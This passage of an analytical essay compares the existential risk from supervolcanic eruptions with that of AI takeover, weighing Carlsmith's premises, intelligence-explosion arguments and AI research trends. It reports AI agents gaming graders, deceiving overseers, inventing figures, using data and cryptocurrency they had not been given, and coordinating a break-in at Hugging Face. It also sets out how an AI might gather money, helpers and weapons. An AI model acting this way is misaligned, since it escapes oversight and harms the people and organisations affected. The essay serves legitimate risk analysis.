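The last row needs the most caution. Its bound is based on the survival of the genus *Homo*, which lasted through those two million years even though several human species died out. A genus is more likely to survive than any single species in it, so the bound may be too low for *Homo sapiens* alone.

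Even so, the bound helps in assessing Ord's estimate. A bound of 1 in 870,000 per year is about 1 in 8,700 per century for all natural causes of extinction combined, while Ord assigned 1 in 10,000 to super-eruptions alone. The two are consistent only if volcanoes account for most natural risk, if modern people are more vulnerable than their ancestors, or if much of his figure is for permanent collapse rather than extinction.

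The survival record can show that the existential risk from super-eruptions is small, but it is no evidence about the size of the risk from AI, because nobody has lived with advanced AI for long.

### The anthropic shadow

These bounds could be misleading because only survivors can calculate them. Suppose intelligent life could evolve only after ten million years without a major asteroid impact. Every intelligent species would then find no major impacts in the ten million years before it evolved, however often asteroids usually struck. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this bias the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. If it is strong, humanity might have survived this long through luck rather than because the risk was low.

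To measure the bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added a second event to their model, the moment when a species becomes able to study its own past. They then recalculated the bounds using only histories in which this moment came before extinction.

In the simplest version, the moment has the same chance of arriving every year. However small the researchers made that chance, the bounds rose by less than a factor of two. The probable bound rose from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, and the near-certain bound from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

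The effect is small because species that survived long enough in a dangerous world to develop science would usually have much shorter histories than ours. Suppose a species typically goes extinct after 1,000 years and takes a million years to develop science. Almost all of the few species that developed science in time would have done so unusually early, after about 1,000 years, whereas humans have a history of hundreds of thousands of years.

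This reply fails if science cannot develop early. If a species needs exactly 200,000 years to develop it, every species that does the calculation will find at least 200,000 years of survival behind it, so the record provides no evidence about risk. The bias is also severe if science requires a long series of improbable steps, about 16 in one version of the model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject both cases because they require implausible confidence that nobody could have developed science much sooner. They point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

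Making art is very different from doing geology, though. Science may have required farming, and farming may have required the stable, warm climate of the last 10,000 years or so. The last 200,000 years included only one earlier warm period of this kind, about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago. If science did depend on such a climate, an early start was less likely than the simplest model assumes, and the shadow could exceed a factor of two.

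Better evidence against a strong anthropic shadow comes from animals whose survival did not affect whether humans would be here to study the record. The highest fossil-based estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or 1 in 560,000 per year for a typical species. If super-eruptions often wiped out widespread mammals and humans had merely been lucky, that rate should be much higher. The great apes that survived Toba without a bottleneck are further evidence against a strong shadow.

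### Whether the past is a guide to a world that depends on trade

A more practical objection is that humanity has changed. Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argues in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) that 200,000 years of survival are little evidence of how modern civilisation would cope. Early humans found their own food and did not depend on power grids or supply chains. Civilisation has existed for only about 10,000 years, and no super-eruption has happened in that time. Baum gives the example of a future world with no subsistence farmers. If civilisation collapsed and subsistence farming became the only way to survive, humans could die out in a disaster that their ancestors would have endured.

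The eruptions themselves may also have become more harmful. Cassidy and Mani cite simulations in which a warmer climate increases the cooling from large tropical eruptions by up to 60%.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept part of this objection. Their bounds apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and they acknowledge that modern conditions could make a natural danger worse. But they use the bounds to calculate that modern conditions would have to multiply the yearly risk of extinction from a natural cause by at least 14, and probably by 87 or more, to raise it to 1 in 1,000.

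Such an increase is hard to believe in the case of extinction. Modern people depend more on trade, but eight billion of them live across every habitable continent, with stored food, medicine, scientific knowledge and weather warnings. Hundreds of millions still live largely on what they grow or catch. Baum himself thinks it unlikely that humans survived for so long by coincidence.

His objection is much stronger when applied to collapse. Hunter-gatherers had no states, cities or industry, so their survival is no evidence that these would survive a super-eruption. The 0.1% cap per century is therefore a cap on extinction only. It can serve as a rough cap on existential risk as well only if a collapsed civilisation would almost always recover.

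### An estimate of one in 30 trillion

Vasco Grilo, a researcher who compares global risks, estimated the chance of extinction directly from the climate evidence. He multiplied three numbers and got 3.38 × 10⁻¹⁴ per year, or about one in 30 trillion.

| Factor | Grilo's value | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an eruption worse than Toba | 1 in 74,002 | None in the 74,000 years since Toba |
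| Chance that such an eruption cools the surface by at least 5°C | 0.25% | Droplets would have to stay smaller than on McGraw's most pessimistic curve |
| Chance that this cooling causes extinction | 1 in a million | A typical mammal species lasts about a million years |

The first number comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event that has not happened in *n* trials as 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). The result fits the evidence reasonably well, since Rougier and colleagues estimate that eruptions of Toba's size occur between 60,000 and 6 million years apart. But a smaller, more common eruption might cool the planet as much if it were rich in sulphur.

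The second number is much less reliable. McGraw's most pessimistic curve combines the largest plausible droplets for Pinatubo with the smallest for Samalas. Grilo gave each of these limits a 5% chance of being wrong in the direction that produces more cooling, and multiplied the two to get 0.25%. This assumes that the errors are independent and, more seriously, that McGraw's method is right. Other climate models, including Enger and colleagues' model, produce much more than 5°C of cooling, and a cautious forecaster would give them far more than a 0.25% chance of being right.

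The third number is the weakest. If a typical mammal species lasts a million years, its chance of dying out in an average year is about one in a million. Grilo used this as the chance that humans would die out after the worst eruption in 74,000 years. This implies that a year of extreme cold and failed harvests is no more dangerous to a species than an average year.

His own assumptions suggest a higher number. Suppose that disasters which happen once every 74,000 years cause 1% of mammal extinctions, while slower processes such as competition and changing habitats cause the rest. Each disaster would then have to kill off about 0.07% of the species that lived through it, which is 740 times Grilo's figure:

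*(1% × 1 in a million) ÷ (1 in 74,000) ≈ 0.07%*

Humans are much harder to wipe out than a typical mammal, so the probability of extinction may still be tiny. Grilo also estimated that 5°C of cooling would leave about 2,180 kilocalories per person per day if people adapted well, above the 1,910 he considered sufficient. This estimate supports a low probability better than the lifespan of mammal species does, but it depends on cooperation that could fail in a famine.

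More cautious inputs give a much higher risk. If a super-eruption happens once every 17,000 years, with a 10% chance of at least 5°C of cooling and a 0.1% chance that such cooling leads to extinction, the risk is about 6 in a billion per year, or roughly 1 in 1.7 million per century. That is more than 100,000 times Grilo's estimate, but still about 170 times lower than Ord's, which also includes permanent collapse. Extinction is still very unlikely with these inputs, as Grilo concludes, but the estimate depends heavily on them. When an estimate is as low as one in 30 trillion, the chance of a serious mistake in the calculation is also far greater than the estimated risk.

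### Eruptions as a risk factor

The volcanologist Mike Cassidy, who helped produce the one-in-six estimate for magnitude 7 eruptions, agreed with Grilo that the risk of extinction from an eruption alone is extremely low. He thinks explosive eruptions will never be the sole cause of extinction. But he objected that Grilo had asked the wrong question, because an eruption could be a risk factor that leaves humanity less able to survive something else.

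A failed harvest could lead to export bans, mass migration or a war over food, and a weakened world might fail to contain a pandemic it would otherwise have stopped. Cassidy thinks the state of the world matters more than the size of the eruption. The same loss of crops would do more harm if China were politically isolated, for example, than if countries were trading freely. He pointed out that many past societies collapsed around the time of an eruption, and that although the eruption was rarely the only cause, many would probably have survived without it. The worst collapses did not always follow the coldest years.

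Grilo answered that each added event makes a chain of events less likely, so a super-eruption followed by a nuclear war is less likely than either alone. He added that other catastrophes also have knock-on effects, so counting them would not necessarily move volcanoes up the ranking. He also thinks the world has become better at coping with food shortages, since the global death rate from malnutrition fell by 78% between 1990 and 2019.

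Cassidy and Grilo had the same disagreement about the Ethiopian famine of 1983 to 1985, in which about half a million people died. Cassidy blamed a 1982 eruption for the drought that preceded the famine. Grilo replied that civil war and government policy had also caused the famine, so the eruption could not account for all of the deaths. Cassidy's answer to the general point was that several causes have acted together throughout history.

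Grilo is right that a combination can never be more likely than its least likely part. But the links in this chain are not independent. A war is more likely during a worldwide famine than in an ordinary year, so multiplying the usual chance of a war by the chance of an eruption would give too low a figure. The risk that eruptions add in this way is:

*added risk = chance of an eruption × increase in existential risk from other threats if it happens*

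If a super-eruption raised the existential risk from other causes by one percentage point, it would add 0.67% × 1%, or about 1 in 15,000 per century. That is close to Ord's estimate for super-eruptions, even though it excludes any chance of the eruption directly causing extinction. Magnitude 7 eruptions could matter even more because they are much more common. At a chance of 8% to 17% per century, an increase of a tenth of a percentage point would add between 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 6,000.

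Nobody has measured either increase, and Cassidy considers it unscientific to put numbers on anything so uncertain. Grilo replied that readers told only that the risk is "low" might take that to mean anything from zero to 0.01% per year, and that critics can at least correct a number. Grilo's argument is the better one here, because comparing volcanoes with AI requires some idea of the size of both risks.

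The comparison must also avoid counting the same catastrophe twice. If an eruption led to a nuclear war that ended humanity, the loss would be attributable to both, since preventing either would have avoided it. The same would apply if famine after an eruption made governments desperate enough to hand control of critical systems to AI they did not trust.

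## How an AI takeover could happen

The case for expecting an AI takeover starts with people building very capable AI systems that pursue goals, and having strong reasons to use them. Some of these systems would be misaligned and would seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. People would fail to correct them, and the loss of control would become permanent.

### Why a misaligned system would seek power

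Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces the usual reasoning to two theses of Bostrom's. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different final goals would find many of the same things useful in pursuing them. A system cannot finish its work if someone switches it off, and more money or computing power helps with nearly any goal. Bostrom's hypothetical superintelligence fits this pattern, since it turns the solar system into a calculating machine only to solve a mathematical problem.

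Neither thesis shows that real systems will behave like this. Harmful goals may be possible but rare if training works well. A system also gains little from seeking power if its goal is to finish a small task in the next hour, or if people would certainly catch it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, therefore treats power-seeking as dependent on a system's abilities, its goals, how far ahead it plans and its situation.

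Modern AI systems could develop misaligned goals during training, because developers don't write goals into them directly. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If the system cheats and the grader misses it, training strengthens the cheating. Similarly, Carlsmith points out that a system penalised for lying might learn to avoid only the lies that its trainers can detect.

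He also contrasts a power-seeking system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist cleanup. Volcanic ash is passive in the same way. An eruption doesn't adapt to preparations such as storing food for a volcanic winter, whereas a capable AI system might learn of the measures against it and work around them.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the argument as six premises about the period up to 2070, and gave each a probability assuming the ones before it were true. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do.

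| Premise | Probability | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | AI may progress too slowly |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialised tools may do the same work |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | Training and testing may remove most of the tendency |
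| Some systems in use seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | Earlier incidents may have made people careful |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | A trillion dollars of damage is far short of a takeover |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future |

The risk is the product of the six:

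*0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05*

That is about 5% by 2070. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. The method can also make the estimate too low. People hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the product of their probabilities. They may also underestimate how much more likely a later premise becomes once the earlier ones are true. And AI could take over even if one of the premises were false, which makes the product a lower bound. In the other direction, Carlsmith noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it,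 and that this had probably influenced him.

The first two probabilities now look too low. Companies compete to sell AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and some of these agents can find and exploit security flaws that nobody knew about. It is debatable whether they already meet Carlsmith's full definition, but 65% by 2070 is hard to defend. If the first two premises are certain and the other four keep their 2021 values, the risk roughly doubles:

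*0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10*

By the same arithmetic, a person who accepts the first two premises could put the risk of takeover at one in ten thousand, Ord's figure for super-eruptions, by giving each of the other four premises a probability of 10%. A person could also reach that figure by being almost certain that one premise is false, for example because they think people would always regain control in time. Either view is possible, but such scepticism needs strong reasons, not just a general feeling that the scenario is far-fetched.

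### What a system would need to prevail

Getting power is much harder for an AI system than seeking it. Carlsmith's list of ways it could gain power begins with ordinary resources. The system could earn money by selling services or investing, or it could steal money. It could then rent computing power to run more copies of itself or train better systems. Copies of one system might cooperate more smoothly than people do. But computing power is in heavy demand, and a factory for advanced chips costs billions of dollars and takes a long time to build.

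An AI system could use human helpers to do whatever it could not do itself. It could pay them, promise them wealth or health, persuade them that its cause was right, or blackmail them. Some might never learn who they were working for. The system could also support a political party or a dictator in exchange for influence. But large projects are hard to hide, because laboratories and factories need buildings, deliveries and staff.

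Weapons would let an AI system threaten or kill people. It might survive a biological weapon that humans would not, and threats of nuclear retaliation work badly against an enemy with no fixed location. But the system might not need violence. It could gain a great deal of power by providing services everyone wanted, and its users would object to anyone switching it off.

An AI system that outperforms the best individual hacker could still lose to a large security team that has AI of its own. Defences would improve as attackers did, and the need for physical experiments would slow the scientific work of even a very intelligent system. Carlsmith therefore didn't think a system that tried to take over was certain to succeed.

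### How far robots matter

Robots would make a takeover easier, but an AI system could gain control without them. An automated factory or power grid would be easier for it to control than one that needs human workers. Carlsmith considers general-purpose robots and flexible automated manufacturing especially important because they would allow a system to build many other things. Without robots, a system could rely on people to do the work. For example, a government that followed its advice on every important matter would give it control of an army and a police force.

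Human rulers who seize power have always needed soldiers and workers to carry out their orders. These people can refuse, which has limited what rulers could do. An AI system would face the same limit unless it had enough armed drones and robots to do without human labour.

Robots matter most for what happens after a takeover. Computers need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and at present people supply all of these. An AI system that killed everyone before robots could take over this work would soon stop running. It would have a strong reason to keep people alive until robots could mine ore, maintain power stations and make chips, and those people would have some power to bargain or sabotage. A shortage of robots therefore lowers the risk of extinction more than the risk of disempowerment. This protection may not last, because companies have commercial reasons to build robots that can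 do these jobs.

### Sudden and gradual takeover

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A "decisive" risk is an abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligence, that ends humanity or ruins its prospects. An "accumulative" risk builds up through smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the loss of trust in institutions. Society could survive each of these alone, but together they weaken it until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

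The accumulative path could be an existential catastrophe without being a takeover, because AI might control nothing after the collapse. It is more like the scenario in Cassidy's argument about eruptions, where a weakened world succumbs to something it would otherwise have survived.

In a gradual takeover, civilisation might keep running well. Companies and governments would hand one decision after another to AI because it was faster or cheaper, and those that refused would fall behind. Eventually nobody would understand the systems well enough to take the decisions back. *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses this possibility. One of its co-authors thinks humans could lose control either quickly or gradually, according to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*.

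Carlsmith's argument applies whether AI improves suddenly or gradually, and it doesn't require one system to defeat all the others. Chimpanzees have no say in their future even though no single human or institution rules the world, and people could end up in the same position among many competing AI systems. The speed of improvement matters because it determines how long people have to notice and fix mistakes. They would have the least time if AI systems took over the research that improves AI.

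### What current systems have done

Carlsmith expected weaker systems to give warnings before any takeover, for example by lying, breaking out of test environments or taking access that nobody had given them. For several years, most of the evidence came from artificial situations that researchers had designed to provoke bad behaviour, according to Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory*. That is no longer so. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, excludes such tests and lists 24 incidents from public documents. METR believes that most of them happened during real use. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed 21 of them in reports about its own models. METR has found dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

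#### Misalignment

The clearest evidence that training can produce goals nobody intended comes from an experiment by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. A model whose goal is to please its grader usually behaves just like one whose goal is to do what its developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave copies of the same model opposite false beliefs. One copy learned from invented documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

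The researchers repeated this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed wishes grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In coding tests, the model also increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers, though this trend was stronger in some tests than in others. A model that another team had trained to cheat was more than twice as sensitive to the grader as the original model.

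These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the product OpenAI sold. Aiming for a high score is also very different from aiming to run the world, although Højmark and colleagues mention that a model might, in the extreme case, try to seize control of the scoring. The more immediate problem is that such a model would do well on safety tests because it is trying to pass them. Some models also recognised the researchers' questions as a test and answered accordingly.

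OpenAI began publishing regular reports of misaligned behaviour in September 2026. The first six are in Forlini (2026), *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. In one, an unreleased model left notes on 27 occasions instructing itself to disregard its usual constraints and to feel "no obligation to be subservient". Another model left instructions for its future self to conceal mistakes from the people overseeing it. A third invented figures after failing to find the real ones.

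OpenAI had disclosed 19 rogue AI incidents by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes two cases in which agents considered whether they were allowed to do something and then did it anyway. One downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website that had denied it access. The other spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that nobody had given it, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI learned of several incidents only months later. It also chooses which cases to publish, so we can't tell from the list how common such behaviour is.

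#### Power-seeking

The evidence for power-seeking is weaker, and most of it comes from one incident in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents taking a test of hacking ability gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they found ways to communicate. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that 700 took part in the attack. Cotra was one of the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling AI systems.

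The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Most agents had already obtained an answer by cheating, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had found it. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

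Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, since nobody had trained them to value access for its own sake. Some sacrificed their own results so that others could learn something. Other agents refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical, and a few tried to stop it.

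None of the agents tried to gain lasting power. Cotra says they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to play a long game, and that they tampered with records to deceive an automated scorer, not people. None of the cases OpenAI published involved a plan to control a company or a government. These incidents support the claim that AI systems will break rules and gather resources to complete a task. They don't show that a system would keep those resources after finishing the task, which a takeover would require.

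Cotra nevertheless thinks the incident is "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. In her scenario, agents secretly establish themselves inside an AI company and recruit newer, more capable models. The company hands over more and more of its work until the agents control how it develops AI. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on the company's systems, and the agents could use that dependence to seize power. She expects agents to be capable of the first step, though not necessarily the rest, within about six months of the report.

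Her scenario is useful because it is specific. The 50% figure is much less useful, because it reflects how much the agents' behaviour had worsened in half a year, not how close they were to a takeover. A takeover would still require, among other things, a lasting shared goal, the ability to hide their activity from people looking for it, and control of armed force. Each of these could be harder to achieve than everything the agents did in July.

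#### Correction

OpenAI's response gives some support to both sides. One of its teams had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. The company discovered the agents' activity on 19 July, about a week after the break-in. It then isolated the main model, paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold. People regained control, but a more ambitious system might have used the delay.

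OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards. It later found that models could be more than a hundred times less likely to break into other systems when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. It also calculated that its existing monitoring system, had it been running, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the outside investigators couldn't check everything because OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

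Anthropic said in July that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both put much of the blame on small operational mistakes that let agents reach the internet and on tasks that were too hard or impossible, according to their reports, which ITPro covered in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Such mistakes are easy to fix individually but also easy to make, and the takeover argument doesn't depend on every developer making them.

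### Whether AI would have such goals

The instrumental argument doesn't depend on AI having a drive to dominate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were trying to pass a test. Many people doubt the argument because AI didn't descend from animals that fought over mates and territory, and so may have no such drive.

A better version of this doubt is that developers may build systems that care only about their current task, which would have no reason to prepare for a takeover years away. Carlsmith took this seriously. He thought it plausible that strong training against visible power-seeking would help a lot, and he gave a 60% chance that safe systems would not be much harder to build than dangerous ones that looked attractive. The evidence from 2026 should lower that 60% somewhat, since developers who were trying to build obedient systems failed in ways they didn't notice for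 months. That evidence is less informative about long-term goals, but companies may create those on purpose, because an agent that can run a business for a year is worth more than one whose goals last only a day.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

A takeover that ended in extinction would have to reach every remote community. In 2025, Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND studied this problem in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they found that AI could conceivably cause human extinction, but that doing so would be extremely difficult. They thought nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to kill everyone even if AI caused them, and considered pandemics a bigger threat. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seemed to him more real concerns than AI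 doom.

A pandemic that missed a few islands would not cause human extinction. A super-eruption is also unlikely to cause extinction, because some people would probably survive somewhere.

After an eruption, conditions improve for survivors within a few years as the haze clears and crops grow again. They might not improve after an AI takeover. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies to Vermeer that an AI system that had gained control could search for survivors indefinitely, or make some people kill others, as genocidal governments have done with simple technology. This reply is convincing only about what would follow a complete takeover, and is not evidence that one could succeed.

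Vermeer's study is a good reason to give a low probability to an AI system killing everyone in a single attack. It has much less bearing on disempowerment.

### Whether people would respond in time

Serious accidents usually lead to new rules. Carlsmith expected that high-profile failures could lead to product recalls, laws, international agreements, and perhaps bans that would have seemed unthinkable beforehand. Several countries cut back nuclear power after accidents, and people have largely avoided human cloning. After the July incident, OpenAI delayed research at considerable cost, and the heads of several American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, called for development to slow down.

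Carlsmith gives several reasons why this might not be enough. People can recognise a problem without knowing how to solve it, and a quick fix may stop the visible behaviour while leaving its cause in place. More capable systems would be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so incidents could become rarer while the danger grew. Some developers would continue because they thought the risk was small or the profits large, and this would put pressure on the careful ones. Carlsmith cites climate change as a warning that didn't work, since scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree on the problem in the 1980s, yet emissions continued.

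Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said in Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* that he hoped the Hugging Face incident would alert the national security community, and that if it didn't, the next incident might. Cotra fears there may never be another warning as clear, because future agents could hide their activity better and companies could cover up the problem. Early incidents make a takeover less likely, but how much less depends on whether developers correct the training that causes them or only fix the security flaws the agents used.

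### Whether rival AI systems would check one another

A misaligned system would face AI that companies and governments use to detect intruders, defend networks and investigate suspicious behaviour, and it might have to compete with other misaligned systems for the same resources. Carlsmith thinks any realistic account of a takeover has to include these defences. Some agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that even copies of the same model don't always act together.

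Most of the agents did cooperate, though, despite having separate tasks and little to gain individually. This is only limited evidence about how rival systems would behave, because one internal model drove most of the attack and systems from competing companies might act differently. Misaligned systems with different goals could still find it worthwhile to work together against people, and if they fought instead, the winner might not be one that humans controlled. Safe systems could also be at a disadvantage if making them safe costs money or makes them less capable.

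Rival AI systems are most useful as checks on each other when they fail for different reasons. If every major developer trains its models with automated graders that sometimes reward cheating, a model assigned to monitor another could have the same fault as the model it monitors.

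## Whether an intelligence explosion makes takeover nearly certain

If AI systems did the research that improves AI, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, and progress would accelerate into an intelligence explosion. Some writers think this would make a takeover almost inevitable. If they are right, the existential risk from AI is close to 100%, far higher than any plausible estimate for a supervolcanic eruption.

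### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good thought that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

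Good's reasoning shows that machines could improve machines, but not that they would do so quickly, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Bostrom dealt with this in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) by writing the speed of progress as a ratio:

*rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

In Bostrom's model, the rate of improvement is optimisation power, the skilled effort put into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, which is how hard the system is to improve. Once the AI supplies most of the effort itself, each improvement increases optimisation power, so progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as fast. Bostrom expected that a takeoff, if it happened, would be explosive, and warned that the leading project could gain enough of an advantage to control the world.

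In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked what returns a mind would get from using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. He presented this as an open problem.

He and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for the much stronger conclusion that every person on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. They argue that developers train AI systems but don't choose the goals the systems end up with. They compare this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy. Humans then invented sweeteners that provide almost none. A superintelligence's goals might be just as remote from what its developers rewarded, and very few possible goals are best satisfied by a world full of living people. Developers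 also couldn't learn by trial and error, because nobody would survive the first serious failure.

The book's argument doesn't depend on predicting how the AI would win. Someone who plays a top chess program can be confident of losing without foreseeing its moves.

Yudkowsky and Soares predict disaster only if someone builds a superintelligence. They campaign for an international ban, which would be pointless if they thought disaster was certain whatever people did. Their argument requires a superintelligence but not an intelligence explosion, since a superintelligence that took thirty years to develop could be just as dangerous. An explosion would make superintelligence likely to arrive soon and with little warning.

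### Four premises

The case for near-certainty needs four claims to be true:

1. Machines will eventually do AI research as well as people.
2. This will start an intelligence explosion.
3. The resulting AI will be able to overpower humanity.
4. It will be misaligned and will take over to achieve its goals.

Suppose each premise has a 95% chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance that all four are true is:

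*0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81*

An 81% chance of takeover would be appalling, but it is well short of certainty. Reaching 95% would require nearly 99% confidence in each of the four premises. A single doubtful premise lowers the total sharply. If three premises are at 99% and one is at 50%, the total is 49%.

Like Carlsmith's estimate, the product leaves out other routes to takeover. For example, AI could take over gradually, without an intelligence explosion. If the chance of takeover were one in five whenever a premise failed, the total would rise from 81% to 85%. Takeover would therefore be nearly certain only if it were also very likely when a premise failed.

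Ranking AI takeover above a supervolcanic eruption requires much less confidence in the premises than calling takeover nearly certain. Giving each premise a 50% chance produces a combined probability of about 6%. That is more than 600 times Ord's estimate of the existential risk from super-eruptions, although his estimate covers a hundred years and the premises have no time limit.

### Whether AI will do the research

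The first premise is fairly easy to accept because of the word "eventually." It would be false only if a catastrophe or a lasting ban stopped AI development, or if machines always remained worse than people at some essential part of the work. The recent evidence is mostly about how soon machines will catch up.

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long skilled people took to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR (2026) found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that horizons on its largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

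If the faster trend continued, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in a little over six doublings, or about 22 months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. A 2.3-fold error in the horizons would move the date by only about four months.

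It is much less certain that longer horizons mean a proportional increase in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that progress from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A program can also mark most of the tasks, and AI companies can train models on tasks like these by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up might not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's tests of judgement support this warning. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered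 none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing which research to pursue is more like these tasks than like fixing a program.

AI companies already give a substantial share of their research to AI. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People there still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

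Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in the software that runs the company's models.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. With the required success rate set at 80% instead of 50%, an extrapolation from METR's data gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate from its own work, which was about 12 minutes. An agent can fail one short task in five and still succeed on nearly half of the longer ones.

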